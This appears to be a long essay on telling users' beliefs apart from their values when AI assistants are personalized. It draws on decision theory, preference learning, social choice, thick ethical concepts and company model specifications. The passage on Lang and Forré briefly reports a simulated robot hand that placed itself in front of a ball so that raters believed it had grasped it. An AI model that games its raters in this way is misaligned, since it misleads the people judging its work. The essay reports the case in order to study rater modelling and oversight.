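The new probabilities and utilities fit the choices equally well because the change divides every act's expected utility by the same number. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1/4 after a cure and 1 after a failure, which turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.5.

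Savage's probabilities are unique only if the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. Choices can't establish this, even though they can show that a person ranks outcomes in the same order in every state. Both people in the example prefer more money to less whether or not surgery works, but the strength of that preference differs.

Health is a standard example of state-dependent utility. Mononen mentions people choosing health insurance, and warns that a researcher who wrongly assumes state-independent utility can misidentify those people's beliefs. An assistant that gives medical advice would face this problem constantly.

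Decision theorists have found ways to separate beliefs from values, but these generally require more than ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives probabilities and utilities together by also using the person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. For example, a developer could ask which bets a patient would take if surgery were known to work half the time. The answers would show what money is worth to the patient if the surgery works and if it fails, and the patient's real bets would then reveal how likely the patient thinks it is to work.

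According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique probability, but a related system does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) improves on the related system by using preferences over lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome, such as being cured and receiving 100 dollars. Nobody can offer a cure as a lottery prize, so a developer would have to ask about such lotteries hypothetically.

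In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that some models of belief are less exposed to this problem than others. Baccelli also disputes the prevailing view that the problem can be solved only when people can influence the uncertain event.

### What economists assume about beliefs

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming they know what people believe. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) uses the ultimatum game to show how much can depend on this assumption. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people care about fairness.

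Manski imagines six types of proposer, one for each combination of two values and three beliefs. Three types want as much money as possible. The other three care equally about both players' payoffs, which Manski represents by multiplying the two payoffs. The table shows what each type would offer out of 12 dollars.

| Belief about the chance that the other player accepts | Wants the most money | Cares equally about both payoffs |
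|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | 3 | 6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | 6 | 6 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of everything | 6 | 8 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four want only money, so we can't infer a proposer's values from an offer of half. We could infer them from an offer of 3 or 8 dollars, but only because the list is so short. With more types, those offers would become ambiguous too.

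Mistaken assumptions about beliefs can also make people seem not to care about something. Manski had earlier studied how economists explain decisions to stay in education. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much they would earn with more education, a researcher who assumes they consider their ability may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

The most common assumption is rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule. Labour economists with large datasets disagree about the returns to education, so teenagers probably don't know them either. A developer makes a similar assumption when they interpret a reward model's weights as values even though the model leaves out beliefs. That assumption produces the false burden of 4 for user C.

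### A goal to fit any behaviour

People also make mistakes in reasoning, which adds another unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that when those mistakes are unknown, a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of preferences.

They describe a person in two parts. A reward function $R$ says how good each action is in each situation. A planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains the person's false beliefs and biases as well as their skill. The observer is assumed to know the policy $\pi$ perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn from watching. The task is to find the right pair among all those that satisfy

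$$p(R) = \pi$$

The first theorem is that for every reward function there is a planner that produces the observed policy $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. So C's choice of physiotherapy is compatible with wanting a cure, not caring about one or wanting to stay injured. An AI that guesses wrong could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, its shortfall from the best possible outcome for some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have for any reward function.

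This may seem unimpressive, because a planner that ignores what the person wants is absurd. Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether that preference would help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three degenerate pairs:

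- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can generate $\pi$ from any pair that fits the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. But a few lines of code can build each degenerate pair from $\pi$, so these pairs are barely more complex than $\pi$. All three are therefore among the simplest explanations available. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its exact opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner gives the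 same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program.

The accurate pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and account for details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. The theorem about simplicity also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the accurate pair has the shortest program.

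### What this means for a system with many users

The theorem allows any planner, whereas reward models allow very few. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that everyone compares the scores of two responses with the same kind of random error. Given that assumption, enough varied comparisons determine the differences between a user's scores. The personal weights are therefore not arbitrary, but they describe the user's values only if the assumed planner is right. It is wrong for C, whose belief differs from the one the model assumes.

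The difficulty remains even with more users. If all users share one planner, differences in their behavior rule out the first degenerate pair, because a planner that ignores rewards would make them all behave the same way. But the second pair still fits their behavior, because the system can give each user a reward for doing whatever that user does, and the third pair still fits too. Assuming a shared planner also rules out the differences in belief that the developer needs to find.

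A system can still predict choices. B and C behave alike in the original example, so a single set of weights predicts both correctly. Inferred preferences can also improve recommendations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. But that may be a favourable case, because people who travel the same roads repeatedly learn how long each one takes, while most patients choose a particular operation only once.

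People also infer each other's values every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They propose building some of these into AI systems. This would help with the absurd cases. A developer could assume that patients want to get better and dislike pain, which would rule out wanting to stay injured. But these assumptions wouldn't separate B from C, since both want a cure and dislike surgery. To separate them, the system needs an assumption about their beliefs or evidence of them.

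### Asking for probabilities

Manski's solution is to ask people what they believe. If B says that surgery has an 80% chance of working and C says 50%, the equation $10p - c = 4$ gives a burden of 4 for B and 1 for C. Economists have asked survey questions of this kind since the early 1990s. Manski describes a similar study of contraception. The researcher asked young women in Chicago how effective they thought each method was and what side effects they expected, then combined the answers with their choices to estimate a model of their preferences.

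People often give reasonable answers when surveys ask them for probabilities. On average, Americans predicted their chances of losing a job or lacking health insurance quite accurately, though they overestimated the risk of burglary. But when a survey asked 15- and 16-year-olds for their chance of dying before age 20, the average answer was 20.3%, compared with a historical rate of 0.4%. If the teenagers believed their answers, assuming that they knew the true odds would badly distort any inference about their values, and if they didn't, using their answers would distort it too. The same teenagers gave sensible answers to many other questions, so the problem may be specific to this question.

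Paying people for accuracy might make them more careful. Under a proper scoring rule, the payment depends on the stated probability and what happens, and an honest report maximizes the expected payment. But the payment is in money, so state-dependent utility causes the same trouble as with bets. Take the patient who believes that surgery works half the time and would value money four times as much after a cure. One common rule deducts the squared error of the report from a fixed payment. The patient would do best by reporting the $q$ that minimizes

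$$0.5 \times 4\,(1-q)^2 + 0.5 \times 1 \times q^2$$

The answer is 0.8, not 0.5. An unpaid question avoids this distortion but relies on goodwill.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to stated beliefs, because stating a belief is a kind of behaviour, and a planner could produce false reports for any reason. To use the reports, a developer has to assume that people usually mean what they say about probabilities. This is still a normative assumption, but it is much more plausible than assuming that everybody already knows the true odds. Manski adds that even with data on beliefs, a model of choices needs untestable assumptions about how preferences vary in the population.

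An assistant also can't ask for a probability every time belief might matter. It could ask only in cases like C's, where the answer would change the recommendation.

### Telling people the odds

A developer can also give users new information and observe what they choose. If the developer tells both patients that surgery works 80% of the time and they accept this, C's total for surgery rises from 4 to 7 and C switches to surgery. B already believed it and stays with physiotherapy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, C's probability of choosing surgery rises from 0.12 to 0.73, while B's stays at 0.12. A user like C is now about six times as likely to choose surgery as a user like B.

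*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves a general result of this kind. If people's choices vary randomly because they receive different information, a researcher can identify both their beliefs and their state-dependent utilities by observing their choices in two situations, one strictly more informative than the other. If the researcher knows how the information relates to the truth, one situation is enough.

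In practice, some users won't believe the assistant. C's estimate starts at 0.5 and must rise above 0.7 for C to prefer surgery, which is more than two thirds of the way to the assistant's 0.8. A more sceptical C would still choose physiotherapy and would look like B again, so the developer needs to know how far C trusts the assistant. The developer could find out by asking for C's estimate before and after giving the information.

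Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. She might want money, judge from the cards that she will probably win, and call. Or she might want to charm Bob by letting him win, judge from his confidence that he has the better hand, and call. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If she knew Bob's cards, the goals would lead to different actions, so her choice would show which goal she had.

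Waiting for users to discover the facts for themselves is less informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose average loss from mistakes eventually disappears. Without further assumptions, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. So C's eventual choices might show that surgery suits C, but not how much C minds the burden, which an assistant would need to know to make a recommendation about another operation. The paper obtains stronger guarantees by assuming a particular relationship between the value of an action and how often people choose it.

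### Reward models that allow for mistaken beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) includes beliefs in the reward model itself and shows that choices can sometimes separate goals from beliefs without extra questions. A person compares short clips of an AI's behaviour. In one example, the person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that leaving the left side of the grid brings the robot back on the right. This person may prefer a clip in which the robot heads left into a dead end. A learning method that assumes the person knows the layout will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake.

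Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for what happens at step $t$ of the clip and $V(s_T)$ is what the person expects to follow from its final state, rightly or wrongly. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the choice depends only on $r$. Clips with different endings then reveal $V$. The researchers prove that, if a person's preferences satisfy two axioms, any $r$ and $V$ that fit their choices between clips give the right reward function even when their expectations are wrong. The axioms are demanding. One is that the person compares clips by imagining a single consistent process that generates the future.

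The same idea works for the patients if the developer asks B and C to compare completed outcomes, such as being cured by surgery and being cured by physiotherapy. C's doubts no longer matter because both treatments have worked. C prefers physiotherapy by 1 and B by 4, so C chooses it with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.98. The developer could begin to tell them apart after a few such comparisons.

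However, raters who compare an assistant's written answers don't see outcomes. They judge an answer partly by what they think would happen if someone followed it. That prediction is part of $V$, which still mixes beliefs with values. The method would therefore probably do little to separate the two in ordinary chatbot data unless developers added comparisons of outcomes.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a model of what the rater believes. Its motivating example is an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes moved in front of the ball instead, and raters watching a video thought it had succeeded. If the developer knows the raters believed this, their approval is evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, so the system shouldn't reward the trick.

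In their model, a rater's score for an option is a weighted sum of the features that the rater believes it has. Suppose C scores surgery at 4 and physiotherapy at 6. Let $w_1$ be the weight on a cure and $w_2$ the weight on going through surgery. If the system knows C's beliefs, it can write

$$0.5\,w_1 + w_2 = 4, \qquad 0.6\,w_1 = 6$$

The solution is $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = -1$, which are C's real values. If the system wrongly uses 0.8 instead of 0.5, it gets $w_2 = -4$. With a score for surgery alone, there would be one equation and two unknowns. Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the value of every possible outcome if the rater's beliefs about the options vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

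The model of beliefs is hard to obtain. Lang and Forré show that it doesn't have to be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true one could. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but report no experiments. Errors in the model also cause errors in the inferred values, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically. In C's case, the estimated burden is $10p - 4$, so overestimating C's belief by 0.1 doubles the estimate from 1 to 2.

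Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs affect raters' choices. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. The group that had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than the group that had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

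The researchers think the crash video made people doubt the car's ability, so they wanted it to learn a safer style. Participants who had seen the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's skills, which supports this. But the video may also have made accidents more vivid and led people to care more about safety, a change in values that would produce the same choices. The analysis also covered only 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

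In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with dangerous cliffs, using artificial raters who held different beliefs about how often the agent would slip. At three of the four slip rates they tested, the agent did best when the raters' beliefs were accurate. The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of the AI's behaviour before they judge it, and warn that a selective sample would manipulate the raters instead of informing them. The same applies to an assistant that tells patients the odds.

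### Collecting reasons

Developers could also ask users to explain their choices. C might say "I doubt it would work" and B "I can't take that much time off". A language model could easily tell these apart, and explaining a choice takes less effort than listing probabilities. The explanations also help the assistant choose a follow-up question. After C's remark, it would ask about the chance of a cure rather than about work, since C's estimate could still be either 0.5 or 0.65.

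But people don't always know their own reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. C may express doubts about surgery because doubt sounds more respectable than fear. One way to check C's explanation is to tell C the odds. If C says the problem is the odds, accepts that they are 80% and still refuses surgery, the explanation was probably incomplete.

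Before scoring any values, VISA's developers could use a language model to mark which of the raters' explanations in Community Alignment express a belief about the facts. Someone would still need to check those labels against the raters' own stated probabilities.

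## Whose facts and whose norms belong in the shared part

Even if a developer could tell that user C turned down surgery out of doubt rather than dislike, they would still have to decide how the assistant should respond to that doubt. More data wouldn't settle that question or determine which norms every user's assistant should follow.

### Advising a user who has the odds wrong

C believes that surgery works half the time, while the shared part puts the chance at 0.8. The assistant could recommend the treatment $a$ that maximizes either

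$$\sum_s p_{\text{shared}}(s)\,u_C(a,s) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_s p_C(s)\,u_C(a,s)$$

Both sums use C's values, but the first favours surgery by 7 to 6 and the second favours physiotherapy. An assistant built on the proposed split would apply C's values to the shared probabilities, even though C judges the probabilities differently.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that morality should look past mistaken beliefs and go by people's true preferences. These are the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned about them carefully, and they can differ from the manifest preferences that show in behaviour. C wants physiotherapy only as a way to get a cure with little burden, so if the shared figure is right, C's choice gives up 1 point by C's own measure.

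In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made a similar point about a man who steps onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Mill thought others could pull the man back without infringing his liberty only if the danger was certain and there was no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge might collapse, they should warn him and let him decide. An operation that fails one time in five is more like the bridge that might collapse.

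C may also know something that the assistant doesn't. The figure of 0.8 is an average over many patients, and C may have had a similar operation that failed. If C's own chance is 0.5, physiotherapy is the right choice.

True preferences are also hard to define. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who corrects preferences for ignorance has to decide what counts as full information, and that the preferences themselves don't determine this. A fully informed C might know only the success rate, or might also have watched a film of the operation. The film could change how much C minds the burden, and so alter C's values as well as C's beliefs.

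Finally, replacing beliefs exposes everyone to the same mistake. Imagine 1,000 patients with C's values, for whom surgery is better than physiotherapy if its chance of success is above 0.7. Of these patients, 600 think the chance is lower and 400 think it is higher. If the true chance is 0.8 and the patients follow their own beliefs, the 600 who choose physiotherapy lose 1 each, or 600 in total. An assistant that persuades everyone to have surgery prevents this loss. But if the true chance is 0.5, surgery is worth 2 less than physiotherapy. The 400 who would choose surgery on their own lose 800 in total, whereas with the assistant all 1,000 patients choose it and lose 2,000.

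If those are the only two possibilities, replacing beliefs does better on average as long as the shared figure is right more than two thirds of the time. Figures for a well-studied operation should easily be that reliable. But when the shared figure is wrong, everyone is wrong at once, and the error is harder to discover because no one is left whose recovery after physiotherapy might reveal it. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) lists the writer Virginia Postrel's rules for an open-ended society, which include letting individuals act on their own knowledge and protecting criticism and feedback. Delivering a single set of beliefs to everyone puts some strain on both.

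The assistant can avoid much of this trouble by telling C about the disagreement. It could explain that surgery works about 80% of the time, that C's own estimate favours physiotherapy, and that surgery is the better choice if its success rate is above 70%. OpenAI recommends something similar in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information and may raise it, but shouldn't treat a prediction of what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made".

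That works when C is there to decide. If C has asked an AI agent to pick a health insurance plan without asking further questions, the agent has to use some probability, and either choice overrides something C cares about.

### When people agree for opposite reasons

Deferring to people's judgment may not be safe even when they all want the same thing. Under what economists call the Pareto principle, a group should prefer one option to another if every member does. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that such agreement can be spurious, because people's differences in belief may happen to cancel their differences in value.

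Suppose two villagers, H and J, are voting on a new road. H owns a shop and wants more traffic in the village, while J wants less. H expects the road to bring traffic in, and J expects it to take traffic away. The road would cost each of them 1 in taxes, and having no road is worth 0.

| | Chance that traffic rises | Value if it rises | Value if it falls | Expected value of the road, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
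| H | 0.9 | 10 | −10 | 7 |
| J | 0.1 | −10 | 10 | 7 |

Both vote for the road. But if the true chance that traffic rises is $p$, the road is worth $20p - 11$ to H and $9 - 20p$ to J. H gains only if $p$ is above 0.55 and J only if it is below 0.45, so they cannot both gain. If their utilities are comparable, their combined loss is 2 whatever $p$ is.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler propose a weaker principle, that a unanimous preference should bind the group only when the options depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probabilities. Their example is two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win. H and J likewise disagree about the traffic, so under this principle their vote doesn't count as a reason to build the road.

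Under some technical conditions, they prove that a group that follows this rule, and that maximizes expected utility itself, must have

$$u(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i(x), \qquad p(s) = \sum_i b_i\,p_i(s)$$

where the $b_i$ add up to one. The group's utility combines the members' utilities, and its probability is a weighted average of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so a village could give a traffic engineer's beliefs extra weight without giving the engineer's tastes any more than other people's. With equal weights for H and J, the group's probability is 0.5, each of them expects to lose 1, and the group rejects the road.

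This is a good argument for separating beliefs from values before pooling anything. Ordinary reward models pool choices that already mix the two. If H and J both preferred an answer recommending the road, the model would learn only that the answer was popular.

But under the theorem, a developer can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If every patient believed that surgery worked half the time, the weighted average of their beliefs would also be 0.5, and the system would have to follow their unanimous preference for physiotherapy, whatever the clinical trials showed. A shared part that relies on trials does more than aggregate its users' opinions, and someone has to decide which evidence to trust.

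Agreement about probabilities can also be misleading, and averaging beliefs is a poor substitute for combining the evidence behind them. Suppose two doctors both start at 0.5, and each sees a different favourable test result that raises the estimate to 0.8. Their average is 0.8, but if the tests are independent, someone who saw both results would put the chance at 0.94. Mongin and Marcus Pivato later discussed this kind of problem under the name "complementary ignorance".

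### A personal advocate

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about norms. Two users could agree on how likely a harsh email is to end a friendship but disagree about whether an assistant should help write it.

In the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines that everyone has a personal advocate, an AI agent that represents them as a good lawyer represents a client. The agent would learn the person's values and circumstances through conversation and adjustable settings, and would adapt as the person changed. The user would have complete control over the profile it built.

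The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. If playing the drums at night is worth 40 dollars to a drummer and quiet is worth 25 dollars to the neighbour, both are better off when the drummer pays the neighbour 30 dollars to play. Hardly anyone would negotiate such a deal in person, but advocates could negotiate thousands. No authority would have to decide whether music matters more than quiet, and a user with rare values would have as committed a representative as anyone else.

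Sosebee (2026), in *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, calls the necessary record of a user's values a "values profile" and discusses applying it by giving the AI text about those values or training it on data about them. A separate system would keep the advocate up to date. Sosebee argues that nearly every use of AI would benefit, from coding to personal projects, because users judge the results by their own values. The essay is motivated by Toner's criticism of the tendency in AI safety to look for a single best way and control everything from the top.

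Bargaining favours people with money and leaves out anyone who doesn't know that a deal affects them. An advocate could also help its user deceive or harm other people. Toner accepts that catastrophic misuse of AI could end an open-ended society, so even this outlook allows some common limits. Krier says the hardest part is designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and showing that it is, and Sosebee considers the problem largely unsolved.

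### Limits from society or from communities

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models ...* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-tier system that lets users personalize their assistants within limits set by society. Governments set restrictions that apply to everyone, companies and other organizations add their own rules, and users make their own choices within both.

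The main reason to limit personalization is that it affects people other than the user. Someone who wants an assistant to share their contempt for another group may be satisfied with one that does, but if millions of people have such assistants, society may become more divided. Tuning an assistant only to what its user wants gives no weight to this harm to others. Kirk and colleagues also list risks to the users themselves, including dependence on the assistant and loss of privacy.

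This approach works best for limits that most people support, such as a ban on helping someone build a bomb. On more controversial questions, such as how an assistant should discuss religion or sex, society may have no agreed position to write down.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), including Krier, expect this kind of disagreement to last. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing ... Quilt*, they question what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. If that idea is wrong, a shared part that contained one ethics would impose some people's norms on others indefinitely.

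Leibo and colleagues would instead have an AI learn what is appropriate in each setting. Communities would customize its behaviour, the norms would keep changing, and many overlapping authorities would govern them. This approach aims to manage conflict rather than end it. In some families, relatives expect a doctor to tell them about a grave diagnosis before telling the patient, while in others this would be a betrayal. A medical assistant could follow the local custom without anyone proving which custom is correct.

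A patient whose family customarily shields sick relatives from bad news may still want to hear it directly. A personal advocate would tell them, but an assistant that followed community norms might not. People also belong to several communities at once, so somebody has to decide which community's norms apply. Local norms seem better suited to questions of tact and custom than to conflicts between a community and its members, because the community is a party to those conflicts.

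### Whether preferences are the right thing to store

Others argue that the personal part shouldn't consist of preferences at all. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking of options records what a person chooses but not why. Someone may rank career above relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking looks the same. Hours of scrolling may reflect a wish for connection or an addiction, so an advocate trained on such behaviour could end up serving the addiction.

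Preferences also leave out the connections between values. A person may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because they want to be there for their children. These reasons help predict what the person would want in a new situation and give people something to discuss. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, a preference model records a difference in taste. But the groups may be arguing about truth-seeking and human dignity, and either could persuade the other.

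Edelman and colleagues therefore want "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about and why, and would distinguish values from impulses and fads. An assistant with such a model might learn, when asked about health, that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They would align an assistant with norms for its social role, which everyone affected should help negotiate. These norms would govern the assistant much as professional norms govern what a doctor may do for a patient.

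The criticism of preferences is convincing, but the alternative requires somebody to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which constrains how people speak without choosing what they say. But they class love and responsibility as values and addictions as something else, and a user might sincerely disagree in a particular case. A developer who built this grammar into the shared part would therefore also build in some norms. Edelman and colleagues reply that choosing which preferences to ask about already requires a theory of what matters, so it is better to make that theory explicit. They acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

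### Concepts that describe and evaluate at once

The word "thick" comes partly from philosophy. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams contrasted thin ethical concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", with thick ones, such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage". Calling an act cruel condemns it, as calling it wrong does, but also gives some idea of what happened.

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be separated into a description and a judgment. If it could, the shared part would record whether an act causes great suffering, and the personal part would record how bad that is. Yet before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but weren't normally cruel. And someone can be very cruel without causing obvious pain, for example by corrupting a talented young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent.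 In Putnam's view, we can't identify the cruel acts without using the evaluative point of view that gives the concept its purpose.

Williams held a similar view, drawing on an argument by John McDowell. An outsider who didn't share or at least understand a community's values could memorize which acts its members called cruel, but couldn't tell which new acts they would call cruel. Williams also thought members of a community could have knowledge they express in its thick concepts. Someone who didn't use those concepts couldn't express the same knowledge, so even the statements that belong in the shared part might vary between communities.

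Other philosophers think description and evaluation can still be separated. R. M. Hare treated a thick term as a description combined with a separate commendation or condemnation. That version is vulnerable to Putnam's examples, but Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer a subtler one in *From Thick to Thin* (2009). On their account, calling an act cruel might mean that it is wrong because of certain features to do with suffering, without specifying those features. An outsider who doesn't know which features the speaker thinks make an act wrong can't predict how the speaker will use the word, but its meaning still contains only a thin evaluation and a partial description. Pekka Väyrynen goes further in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), arguing that the evaluation typically isn't part of the word's meaning and that speakers merely convey it by using the word.

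If Elstein and Hurka are right, the split is possible, but it needs a larger personal part than a reward-feature model provides. In such a model, user $i$'s reward would be $w_i\,\phi(x)$, where the cruelty score $\phi(x)$ is the same for everyone. Suppose two users hate cruelty equally, but only one thinks keeping a parrot alone in a cage is cruel. No difference in $w_i$ represents their disagreement accurately, so the score itself has to depend on the user, making the reward $w_i\,\phi_i(x)$.

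A developer could try to replace the concept of cruelty with plainer features, such as pain, isolation and intent, and let each user weigh them differently. This might be good enough in the case of parrots, but Williams and Putnam would expect such a list to fail on new cases, however long it was.

Language models can apply words like "cruel" to situations that nobody has described before, so a system can learn to use a thick concept from examples. The system may still not have separated description from evaluation, because the text it learned from is full of both.

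An assistant can't avoid thick concepts such as cruelty by sticking to neutral language, either. If a user asks whether a notorious tyrant was cruel, "it depends on your values" is a bad answer. If the user asks whether keeping a parrot alone is cruel, the assistant can report that parrots are social animals and often pull out their own feathers when isolated, then say that people disagree about whether it is cruel. Deciding which questions to answer directly and which to present as disputed is itself a judgment about norms, and that judgment is usually built into the shared part.

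### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

Companies have had to settle these questions in practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can change it. Mowshowitz compared the versions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in October 2026. The table leaves out the separate level for developers who build products on OpenAI's models.

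| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by revising the Spec | No contribution to catastrophic risks |
| System | OpenAI, including by sending the model hidden instructions | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| User | Developers and users, by explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity by default |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication | Tone and style |

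A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. But in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, personalization may never override a rule above the guideline level.

Truthfulness isn't among the fixed rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that users may want a different factual stance, but should have to ask for it explicitly so that the change is visible. ChatGPT may therefore adopt a gentler tone with C because of earlier conversations, but it may not quietly lower the success rate it gives for surgery because C seemed doubtful. C could still tell it to assume a 50% chance and work out what follows. An open request can change the factual stance in this way, but it can't override the strictest safety rules, and neither can an inferred preference.

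The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec removed most of the detailed instructions on style and left more of those decisions to users. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision organizes the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site, describes new rules for memory. Preferences that the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference.

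One of these rules concerns other people's expectations as well as the user's. If a user has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant, the model may use this when answering her, but it mustn't reveal the pregnancy in an email she asks it to write to colleagues. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms. It will often be unclear which norms are relevant, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

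Anthropic relies more on its models' judgment. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tries to explain the reasons for the behaviour it wants, and keeps "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes cases, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Businesses that build on Claude can change many of its defaults, and users can change some within the limits those businesses set. A user can ask for harsh criticism or crude language. Anthropic describes honesty as close to a hard constraint, and says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to.

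Neither company lets users, or the communities that Leibo and colleagues have in mind, set the outermost limits. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. But its staff write the fixed rules, with feedback from the public. Kirk and colleagues would give the outermost tier to governments, which have a better claim to speak for society, although a user in an authoritarian country might prefer the company's limits.

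Both documents also depend on how a model interprets words like "harm" and "care", which are thick concepts. Edelman and colleagues object that written principles of this kind don't specify what values are or how they fit together, so a model has to work those out itself. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. The rule against slurs may be the same for everyone, but whether a word is abusive depends on who says it and to whom.

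## Whether personalization leaves factual answers intact

The most direct way to test whether an assistant cleanly separates shared knowledge from individual values is to change a user's profile and see whether its factual answers change. Most of these tests use assistants that store the personal information as text, and their factual answers often do change. How much they change depends on the model, the question and what the profile contains.

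### A benchmark designed to confuse

Sun and colleagues built PFQABench, published in January 2026, to test factual accuracy and personalization together. It has 1,000 questions across 500 users. Half ask about the user's chat history, and half are factual questions that have the same answer for everyone and require combining several facts. The errors of interest are those in which the user's information turns a right answer into a wrong one.

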